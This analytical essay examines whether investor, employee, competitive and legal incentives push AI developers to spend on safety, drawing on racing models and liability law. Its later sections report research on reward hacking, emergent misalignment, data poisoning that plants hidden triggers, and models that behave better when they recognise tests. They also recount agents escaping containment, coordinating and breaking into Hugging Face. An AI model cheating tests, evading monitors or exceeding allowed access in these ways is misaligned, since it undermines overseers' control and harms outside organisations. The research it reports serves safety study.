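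Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone, although it will let independent evaluators work inside the company. If he is right about the tone, Anthropic presumably expects investors to see safety spending as a cost. Lawyers write these documents cautiously, though. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that long lists of risks are common, though including human extinction is not. Anthropic also doubts in the prospectus that insurers could cover a catastrophe.

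The sale succeeded despite the warnings. Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share on 18 November, above its target range of $70 to $78. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised about $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google and Microsoft.

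According to The Paypers, some investors had earlier valued the company higher, at up to $2 trillion in early October. They cut this to about $1.4 or $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and cut it again when technology shares fell sharply in November. None of these cuts is known to have followed news about safety. But investors already knew about the incidents and Amodei's warnings, so the price may have included a discount for them that nobody can observe.

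Investors reacted more clearly to the prospect of a slowdown. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in value over two days in September, after Amodei called for slower development and Altman agreed. According to Hindustan Times, traders feared that developers would buy fewer chips, and shares recovered partly because both men said they would keep investing. Most of the loss fell on companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI, which had not listed their shares, but AI executives almost certainly noticed that investors disliked the idea of slower development.

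An ordinary disaster would hurt Anthropic's shareholders, but the risk of extinction barely affects how attractive its shares are compared with other investments. Mowshowitz makes this point about the company's bonds, which would be as worthless as its shares if AI killed everyone. Investors facing a 5% chance of extinction have the same chance of losing everything whether they own shares in Anthropic, shares in a supermarket chain or a house. That risk may lead them to spend their money sooner, but it gives them no reason to sell one share and buy another.

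Public shareholders couldn't force Anthropic to change its safety spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a trust of people with no financial stake in the company can generally elect most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and the benefit of humanity. These arrangements protect the founders whether or not they choose to give up profit for safety. Together they own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price.

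Being a public company may still add some pressure. Shareholders can more easily sue a listed company that misleads them, and the studies of accounting fraud suggest that investors punish deception severely. If Anthropic hid a dangerous incident, it could lose far more than the incident itself would have cost. Its share price will also let economists measure how investors respond to AI accidents, as Capelle-Blancard and Laguna did for accidents at chemical plants.

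### Employees

A frontier developer depends on a few thousand people, many of whom could easily find work elsewhere. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous year. If 50 of them left over safety and revenue fell by that average for each, the company would lose $330 million a year. The actual loss could be far higher if they were leading researchers, or close to zero if the company could replace them.

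In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary credits his departure with adding to public anxiety about AI (*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Amodei published his call for a slowdown within days, though he had plenty of other reasons to, including two months of incidents. Other worried employees stay, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Such employees may do more for safety by staying than by leaving, but a company has less to fear from their disapproval if it expects them to stay.

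The largest collective effort was a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that over a thousand employees of frontier companies signed it in July 2026. They warned that AI might start to improve too quickly for people to understand or control, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow its development. Nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory also signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

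So many executives supported the request that it was hardly a revolt against company leadership. It was addressed to the government, and an executive could sign it without delaying a release or spending more on safety. It may matter more as evidence that people who know the technology well take the danger seriously, and as support for politicians who want to regulate the technology.

OpenAI's staff showed how much power employees have in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. The board they opposed had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors. Many employees may simply have thought the board had behaved badly, but they also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that his dismissal had put at risk.

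Anthropic's employees now have similar financial interests, since its listing was expected to make thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper. They also have votes through a special class of shares. Mowshowitz explains that these votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, and that employees and founders together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. An employee who has pledged most of her shares still wants them to be valuable, but less of her own wealth depends on the next release.

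## Whether competition between developers raises or lowers safety spending

Competition between developers can raise or lower safety spending. A new release is worth more to a developer and its employees if it comes out before a rival's, which can lead the developer to race, meaning to develop faster or do less safety work because a rival might get ahead. But developers also compete for customers, some of whom will pay for safety.

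Suppose three months of extra safety work would make an AI agent reliable enough to bring in $3 billion of business from banks, but the delay would cost $1.5 billion in other sales. A developer with no serious rival does the work. If a developer does have serious rivals, and releasing three months after them would also cut its chance of winning a market lead worth $100 billion by five percentage points, the delay has an additional expected cost of $5 billion, and the developer skips the work.

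### Competition for customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing deployers. His example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer and the agencies can both pay for extra safety training, and they make their decisions in this order:

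1. The developer chooses how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each agency separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency chooses how much more safety training to do with its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, which determines prices.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the last step first and works backwards. What each booking costs an agency, before the fee, is

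c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the number of safety examples the agency trains the model on, and n is the number the developer trains it on. The parameter a is the cost that would remain even after perfect training, b is the cost of accidents that training can reduce, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general examples help a travel agency less than examples from its own customers.

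Tsoy finds that the agencies do more safety training than would maximise the industry's joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from the other agencies. Those customers are a gain to the agency but not to the industry as a whole. For five agencies with fairly similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), his formulas imply that a cut in one agency's costs is worth 3.7 times as much to that agency as to the whole industry. In this example, if doubling the training halves the accidents, each agency does about 1.9 times as much training as would maximise joint profit.

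Customers aren't necessarily getting too much safety, though, because the comparison leaves out any harm to them that the agencies don't pay for. Including that harm could raise the best amount of training considerably.

Adding competitors can also reduce safety training. If the number of agencies in the example rises from two to five, each sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. Each agency's model then gets about 20% less training. With enough agencies, training increases again, because one improvement to the developer's model helps every agency and the developer can charge them all for it.

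The developer may still do too little safety training. It earns only fees, so it benefits from the training only if it can bargain for a share of what the agencies save. If it gets half of the savings through a flat subscription fee, and ρ is one half, it does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would collectively gain by paying it to do more, but each one negotiates alone, and only after the developer has chosen how much training to do.

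In the basic model, only the agencies pay for accidents. If a regulator made the developer pay for some of the same accidents instead, the developer would raise its fees to cover the cost, and nobody would do more or less safety training. Adding new liability on top of the old makes preventing accidents more valuable, but it also raises the cost of accidents that no training can prevent, which shrinks the business. For example, if the new liability doubled b and left a unchanged, safety training would rise by 41%. If it raised b by 50%, and the cost of unpreventable accidents took up 60% of the gap between a booking's cost and the most any customer would pay, training would fall by 23%.

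The finding that it doesn't matter who is liable assumes that everyone can pay. If a deployer is a start-up with few assets, moving its liability to a company like Google increases what victims can collect, and so gives the two companies more reason to prevent accidents. This makes the judge's refusal to drop Google from Megan Garcia's case more important than it would be in Tsoy's model.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. His formula describes errors such as toxic answers and bad advice, which get steadily rarer as developers add training examples. He mostly studies competition between deployers, but in an appendix he argues that competition between developers would lower their fees without much effect on safety training. However, the developers in his model get no special reward for being first.

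### Competition for the lead

The racing argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

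The chance of disaster depends on how much the teams would hate to see a rival succeed. Suppose ability varies over the same range as safety, and no team knows its own ability or its rivals'. If each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If each considers it half as bad, the chance falls to zero with two teams and 60% with five. A developer convinced that it alone can be trusted with powerful AI might therefore take more risks than one that only wants to make money.

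Armstrong and colleagues also find, to their surprise, that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams learn how capable they both are. A team that sees a rival close behind has more reason to skimp on safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies a race that lasts for months or years. Three developers start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. If the developers go more slowly, they learn more about safety before they reach each new level of capability. A developer tries to maximise

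(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for arriving later) × (B + pΠ)

B is the value of the business a developer keeps even if it loses the race, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and p is the developer's chance of winning it. A catastrophe caused by any of the three developers leaves them all with nothing.

If all three developers wait another month, they lose only 0.25% of their expected payoff, because one of them will still win the prize. A developer that waits alone loses 2.75%, mostly because its rivals become more likely to win. It also considers only a third of the safety benefit, since its caution protects the other two businesses as well as its own. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 25%, the developers together would accept a month's delay that raised it to 25.06%. Acting separately, they would wait only if a month's delay by everyone raised it to about 27.2%.

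In Gan's main example, the three racing developers take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that limits all three equally and maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 5.8% chance of catastrophe.

These numbers depend on assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition in his model so that developers would race at that speed. The model calculates the 69 months and the 5.8% from other assumptions, such as how quickly safety research reduces the danger. It also ignores revenue from customers along the way, so it understates what developers would lose by waiting. The common rule would cut capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%, almost stopping it. If the rule could delay the developers by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe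 would still be 47%.

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The table compares the two cases. Some figures in the last column are calculated from the percentages he reports.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe if the assumed risk is 75% | Chance of catastrophe if the assumed risk is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 75% | 25% |
| Arriving first brings no advantage | 12% | About 10% |
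| Each developer counts all the danger its own research adds | 33% | About 8% |
| Common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |

When the risk is 25% rather than 75%, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the developers would take about 48 months under it. The reward for arriving first also matters less. Removing it does the most good at 75% risk, but at 25%, making each developer account for the danger to the others does slightly more.

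According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for the risk of catastrophe. If the assumed risk is below about 12%, the developers in his model would go faster than he assumes even with no prize for winning, because the danger to their own businesses would be too small to make waiting worthwhile. So a developer that thinks catastrophe is unlikely may hurry without pressure from a rival.

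If one developer alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Publication would do more. If every developer immediately shared all its capability research, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, however, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

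Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. They find that the industry puts more of its resources into speed when more firms are in the race. When the market is large enough, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose from reaching AGI.

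A company might join the race because staying out wouldn't protect it. Suppose a company worth $100 billion thinks its rivals have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys its business. If it stays out, its expected value is $70 billion. If it joins, the risk rises to 35%, but if it survives it has a one in three chance of winning another $30 billion, so its expected value is $71.5 billion. It therefore joins, although it would be much better off if nobody raced.

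Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about what one company's restraint can achieve. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if a company can convincingly commit to going slowly and investing in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. It also reports that limiting computing power can backfire when there are only a few firms, because they may use some of any extra resources for safety.

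### Slowing down without an agreement

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about their own profits. Each can see what the other is doing and change its own development speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that knowledge.

Whether they race depends on how large that risk is. Suppose a firm developing at full speed increases its own profits by 20% a year and reduces its rival's by 10%, and safety knowledge improves half as fast as capabilities can. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow five percentage points faster. But if its rival is already racing, a firm gains ten points of growth by racing too. If the risk of disaster is constant for as long as either firm is ahead of safety, the formulas give these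 results.

| Yearly risk of disaster while ahead of safety | What the firms can do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They can't sustain a slower pace |
| 5% to 10% | They may both race or both slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do |
| Above 10% | They can sustain a slower pace, and always racing is no longer stable |

Between 5% and 10%, both firms would prefer to slow down together. They can do so without a contract if each goes slowly until the other speeds up, then races forever. The threat of a permanent race works only if each firm can notice reasonably soon that the other has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer firms can keep new models secret, the harder the slower pace is to sustain.

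Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other, so information only helps them work out how much risk they must take to win. Real developers make new decisions every few months, so information should usually reduce the danger, provided that it covers the models rivals are using internally as well as those they have released.

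The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also agree about the risk. If one firm thinks it is 12% and the other thinks 2%, the second will want to race no matter what the first does.

### What developers have done

Anthropic's experience is the closest thing to a test of whether a developer can commit to restraint on its own. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in a new version in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

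This fits Gan's prediction that a voluntary promise to go slowly won't hold while rivals remain free to speed up. It also shows why the more hopeful result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues may be hard to achieve. Competitors should slow down only if they believe the commitment, and a company that can rewrite its own policy will struggle to convince them. But developers don't always race. Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each unilaterally paused some of their training after their agents had attacked other organisations. The attacks probably made the danger look larger and better safeguards look more valuable.

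Dario Amodei proposed joint restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. According to the news agency ANI, his three steps were outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Fudenberg and Koh list Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk among the other supporters.

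Anthropic therefore acted alone on measures that need not slow it down, and asked other developers to join it before taking measures that would. A developer that cared only about its lead might have done the same, but so might one that sincerely wanted a slowdown, because evaluators could help show whether rivals were keeping their promises.

Critics have warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits, and the models' predictions are consistent with this. Gan defines the common rule as the one that gives developers the highest joint payoff, and Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may want regulation because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. A rule can be profitable for developers and still make everyone safer, but their support for it isn't evidence that they would give up profit for safety.

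On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

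Gan concludes that higher safety spending won't slow the race. In his model, if every developer raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the other 75% would go to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the chance would be 4.1%.

The exact figures deserve little weight, because developers that used all their computing power for research would have none left for their customers. Gan also doesn't model the controls themselves, which might stop a company from releasing a dangerous system. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so it may do little to help rivals trust each other enough to slow down.

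### What competition law allows

An agreement between competing developers to slow down could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output, whatever the justification. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to train fewer models or delay releases, a court might well see this as restricting output.

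Concern for safety may not excuse such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on price competition among engineers by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe construction. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, reasoning that the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for safety as well as for price and quality. That assumption is reasonable for the safety of a firm's own customers, but the racing models suggest that it can fail when the danger falls on everyone.

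Developers have more freedom to do safety research together or agree on how to test their models. Gan points to Justice Department guidance that applies the "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and standards work, weighing their benefits against any harm to competition. Citing the law firm Crowell & Moring, he notes that the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may still raise antitrust concerns.

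Competitors can lawfully ask the government for a rule that slows all of them, and a limit that Congress imposes isn't an agreement between companies. A developer can also slow down alone and wait to see whether others follow, since American law generally lets companies react to each other's public conduct if they haven't agreed to act together. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cooperate in roughly this way. But private conversations about who will pause, and for how long, could create an unlawful agreement.

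Letting competitors agree on safety is risky. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. AI developers that agreed on a safety standard could similarly treat it as a maximum, and lose the extra investment that Tsoy expects from competition for customers. A law that limits the speed of development but leaves companies free to compete on safety would avoid this problem.

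### Liability shared by all developers

Courts have occasionally made a whole industry share the cost of a harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff couldn't identify which company had made the DES, a drug, that her mother took during pregnancy. The California Supreme Court allowed claims against the manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. A similar rule for AI could help if a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus and investigators couldn't identify which chatbot it was, because the developers would still owe something.

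When investigators can identify which developer caused a harm, splitting the damages among several developers may weaken that developer's incentive to prevent it. Suppose three developers are each worth $1 trillion, and one of them could spend $2 billion to reduce the chance of a $300 billion harm by one percentage point. If that developer alone would be liable, the precaution saves it $3 billion in expected damages, so it spends the money. If the three would split the damages equally, the precaution saves it only $1 billion, which is less than the precaution costs, so it doesn't spend the money.

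For a $5 trillion harm, sharing the loss doesn't weaken the developer's incentive, because the developer would lose its whole $1 trillion either way, and the same precaution still saves it $10 billion. When the loss is shared, the precaution also saves each rival $10 billion, so rivals have good reason to give the developer their safety research or to support a law requiring it to take the precaution.

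Developers might still race if they shared liability for catastrophes. In Gan's model, they race although a catastrophe caused by one developer ruins all of them. Shared liability could even make racing more attractive, since a company that has to pay for its rivals' disasters gains less by staying out. A better rule might base each company's share on how much danger its own work adds, so that slowing down reduces what it owes.

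A company can't lose more than everything it has, however the damages are divided, so charging developers before any disaster would probably affect the race more. In Gan's main example, a developer with a $1 trillion stake would choose the common rule's pace only if it had to pay about $27 billion for each month it sped up its work. That charge is several times larger than any payment a court has yet ordered from an AI developer, and the developer would owe it even if its system never hurt anyone.

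## Whether fixing everyday failures also reduces catastrophic risk

Customers and courts mostly push developers to fix failures that happen often and get noticed. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so much of the hope that ordinary incentives will prevent catastrophes depends on these fixes also reducing catastrophic risk. For example, the work that stops an AI agent from cheating a bank might also stop a more capable agent from taking over its developer's computers.

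Safety spending aimed at everyday failures could also greatly reduce catastrophic risk. In an earlier example, a developer spends $24 million on safety and cuts the chance of a $2 billion harm from 10% to 0.36%. Suppose its system also has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which the developer ignores. If each halving of the everyday risk also halves the risk of catastrophe, the same $24 million reduces that risk to 0.036%. If each halving cuts the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth, it falls only to 0.6%. Weil calls this relationship an elasticity and tries to measure it in his formula for punitive damages.

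Safety work could even make a catastrophe more likely if it makes a system look safer without making it safer, because the developer may then trust the system with more risky projects. A system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in each project has nearly a 3% chance of causing one over three projects.

People who think everyday failures and catastrophes have the same causes can therefore be fairly optimistic, even if they accept that companies ignore most of the harm a catastrophe would cause. Yearly improvements in chatbots may give little reassurance to people who think the causes differ.

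### Reward hacking

The best evidence that everyday failures and catastrophic risks share causes concerns reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Developers train models on programming problems that a computer marks automatically, and a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Customers have reason to object, since a company that asks an agent to repair its payroll software wants its staff to get the right pay, not just code that passes tests.

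In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behavior. They gave a model hints about possible hacks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where those hacks were possible. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, such as sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious people and pretending to share its developer's aims. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehavior "emergent misalignment". *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the study and repeats part of it.

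The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid's team tried was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model kept cheating, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour. This is plausibly because a model becomes more inclined to break rules when it is rewarded for breaking one, and a model with permission to cheat isn't breaking a rule.

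Jose and Stastny found much the same with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and trained the model five times under each set of conditions. They then put it in situations where it could misbehave for its own benefit. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse. Those trained with an inoculation prompt behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat, and repairing the flawed tests also kept misbehaviour low. But Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tried, so developers can't yet count on it.

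The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes other experiments in which models trained on low-stakes hacks then found new ones in unfamiliar settings.

These results support the optimists. The same training produced both a fault that annoys customers and a tendency to sabotage safety research, so a developer that repairs its scoring to please customers removes a cause of both. However, inoculation removed the broader misbehaviour and left the cheating, which shows that one can occur without the other. A different remedy might remove the cheating that customers see and leave the broader misbehaviour.

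### Fixes that carried over

If developers could fix known failures cheaply, even weak incentives might be enough to make them do it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find fixes for ten failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and checked the model's scores on three to five tests. The researchers hid a further test from the agents.

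The leading methods improved the hidden test score for all ten failures. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly all the failures in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips for training. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers attempted. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the price matters more here than who won, because a company that wouldn't spend $10 billion to reduce a risk it mostly imposes on others might well spend $10 million.

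In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The version Anthropic released, with its full safety training, scored 72%.

One of the smaller results may be the most relevant to commercial incentives. The agents' improvements generalised when they had to satisfy several different tests of the same failure at once, but not when they had only one test to improve on. A developer that rushes to correct one embarrassing answer after it spreads on social media is closer to the single-test case.

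The hidden tests measured the failure the agents were already trying to fix, so the study doesn't answer the hardest part of the question, which is whether fixing flattery, for example, also makes a model less likely to seek power. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that produced the cheating in the Anthropic study. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though none of the methods they reported came from those attempts.

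They warn that agents have no test to improve on when a failure is new or rare, and that some failures may appear only when a model works for days. Safety might then improve more slowly than capability. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) have a related worry that, because much safety research depends on judgements nobody can easily check, automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors, leaving people confident in a dangerous system.

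There is some evidence that safety training lasts. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments that trained agents to be safe and then to be helpful. The researchers expected the second stage to undo most of the first, but 84% of the safety gains remained. This is good news for the optimists, because helpfulness is the quality developers have the strongest commercial reason to keep improving.

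### Fixes that hid the fault

The Anthropic study also contains some of the best evidence against the view that fixing everyday failures reduces catastrophic risk. After MacDiarmid's team gave a misaligned model ordinary chat training, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks, where it acted on its own. Someone who tested it only in conversation would have thought the training had fixed the problem.

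Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced the same pattern deliberately. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them poisonous, and put the poison only in fish dishes. The model gave no harmful answers when a user said he was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned when he said he was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were good chat answers. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 22% were when the researchers asked for the answers in a format that resembled code.

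They then tried training a model on insecure code first and correcting it afterwards with 10,000 examples of good behaviour. This worked much better and removed most of the problem. Misaligned answers were still ten times as common when the question resembled code, but even then the rate was only 0.41%. Whether that is low enough depends on what the model does in the remaining cases and how often people use it. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers.

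The experiments were small and artificial, and no developer would knowingly train a model on poisonous recipes. But developers train on huge collections of examples, and a few bad ones among many good ones could have a similar effect.

A model that is safe in conversation may also act unsafely when given tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six frontier models access to simulated tools, such as a database of patient records, and tried to trick the models into misusing them. All six sometimes refused a request in words but carried it out anyway. Even when the models were told to check that every action was authorised, this happened in 219 of several thousand trials. In some of these cases, the model may have opened the records, realised that they were private and then refused to share them, although a hospital would still have to report a breach.

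*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports experiments in which a model could learn to copy a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one on tasks it had practised. On new tasks, copying the safe teacher was considerably harder, because what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. For example, deleting old files is fine when an agent is tidying a laptop but disastrous when it is keeping a court's records. More practice at behaving safely on some tasks may therefore do little for safety on others.

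In Jose and Stastny's main experiment, a safety measure that seemed to work left the model more misaligned. To protect a model before it learned to cheat, they first trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates, which suggested that the protection had worked. But when it later learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment in different runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

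Commercial pressure could favour this kind of superficial fix. Suppose a developer could eliminate 90% of complaints about its agent either by spending $5 million to train it to behave well in the situations customers complain about, or by spending $50 million to find and remove the cause of the misbehaviour. Customers can't tell the two fixes apart, so the developer has no commercial reason to spend the extra $45 million. The cheaper fix would also leave the cause in place while removing most of the complaints, which were the best sign that something was wrong.

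Optimists reasonably answer that superficial fixes tend to fail. Customers use a popular model in millions of different situations, and a developer that repairs each fault separately may eventually find it cheaper to remove the cause. This argument applies to faults that recur in ordinary use, but not to a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do something drastic, because customers would have nothing to complain about before then.

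### When models recognise tests

Testing may miss hidden faults because, as Bengio and colleagues found, models increasingly recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that special training had cut covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the model often identified its situation as a probable test in its written reasoning, and the researchers found that it misbehaved less when it did so. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

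Suppose a model cheats in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and doesn't cheat in those. It will cheat in 0.1% of all tests. If further training lowers this to 0.01%, the model may now cheat a tenth as often in real use, or it may have learned to recognise 99% of tests and still cheat in real use as often as before. Neither the developer nor its customers can tell which from the test results alone.

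Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made their larger models more aware of being tested. This precaution is sensible, but it works only if the awareness appears in something researchers can measure, such as the model's written reasoning.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful real case because it began with reward hacking. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and had tried to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past these controls, shared information through an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

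The agents don't seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it, so they kept going. They were wrong about the scoring, and the attack didn't improve their results.

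OpenAI already had good commercial reasons to stop its models from cheating. It says it had invested significantly in finding and fixing reward hacks before the attack. Yet a training run that contributed to the main model involved had rewarded elaborate forms of cheating, and these had become more common during the run.

Optimists can point out that the attack grew out of cheating, an ordinary fault that developers could recognize without any theory about AI seeking power. A developer that had fixed the cheating would probably have prevented the attack. The safeguards OpenAI had built for its customers also seem to work, although they weren't running during the test. When OpenAI later ran the model with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The system OpenAI uses to monitor models' reasoning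 would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in.

Pessimists can reply that commercial pressure gave OpenAI a strong reason to protect its products but a much weaker one to protect the public from its experiments. The main model was for internal research, so no customer was using it or could complain about it. This gap is especially bad because companies usually run their most capable models internally first.

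A hundredfold improvement may also be less reassuring when many agents work at once. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of attacking an outside company, and safeguards cut this to 0.1%. If 1,000 agents act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is still 63%. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did not act independently. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

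The incident also casts doubt on the expectation that small failures will give developers time to prevent large ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one team had seen an agent using the message board, as well as other cases of forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't understand how important these observations were.

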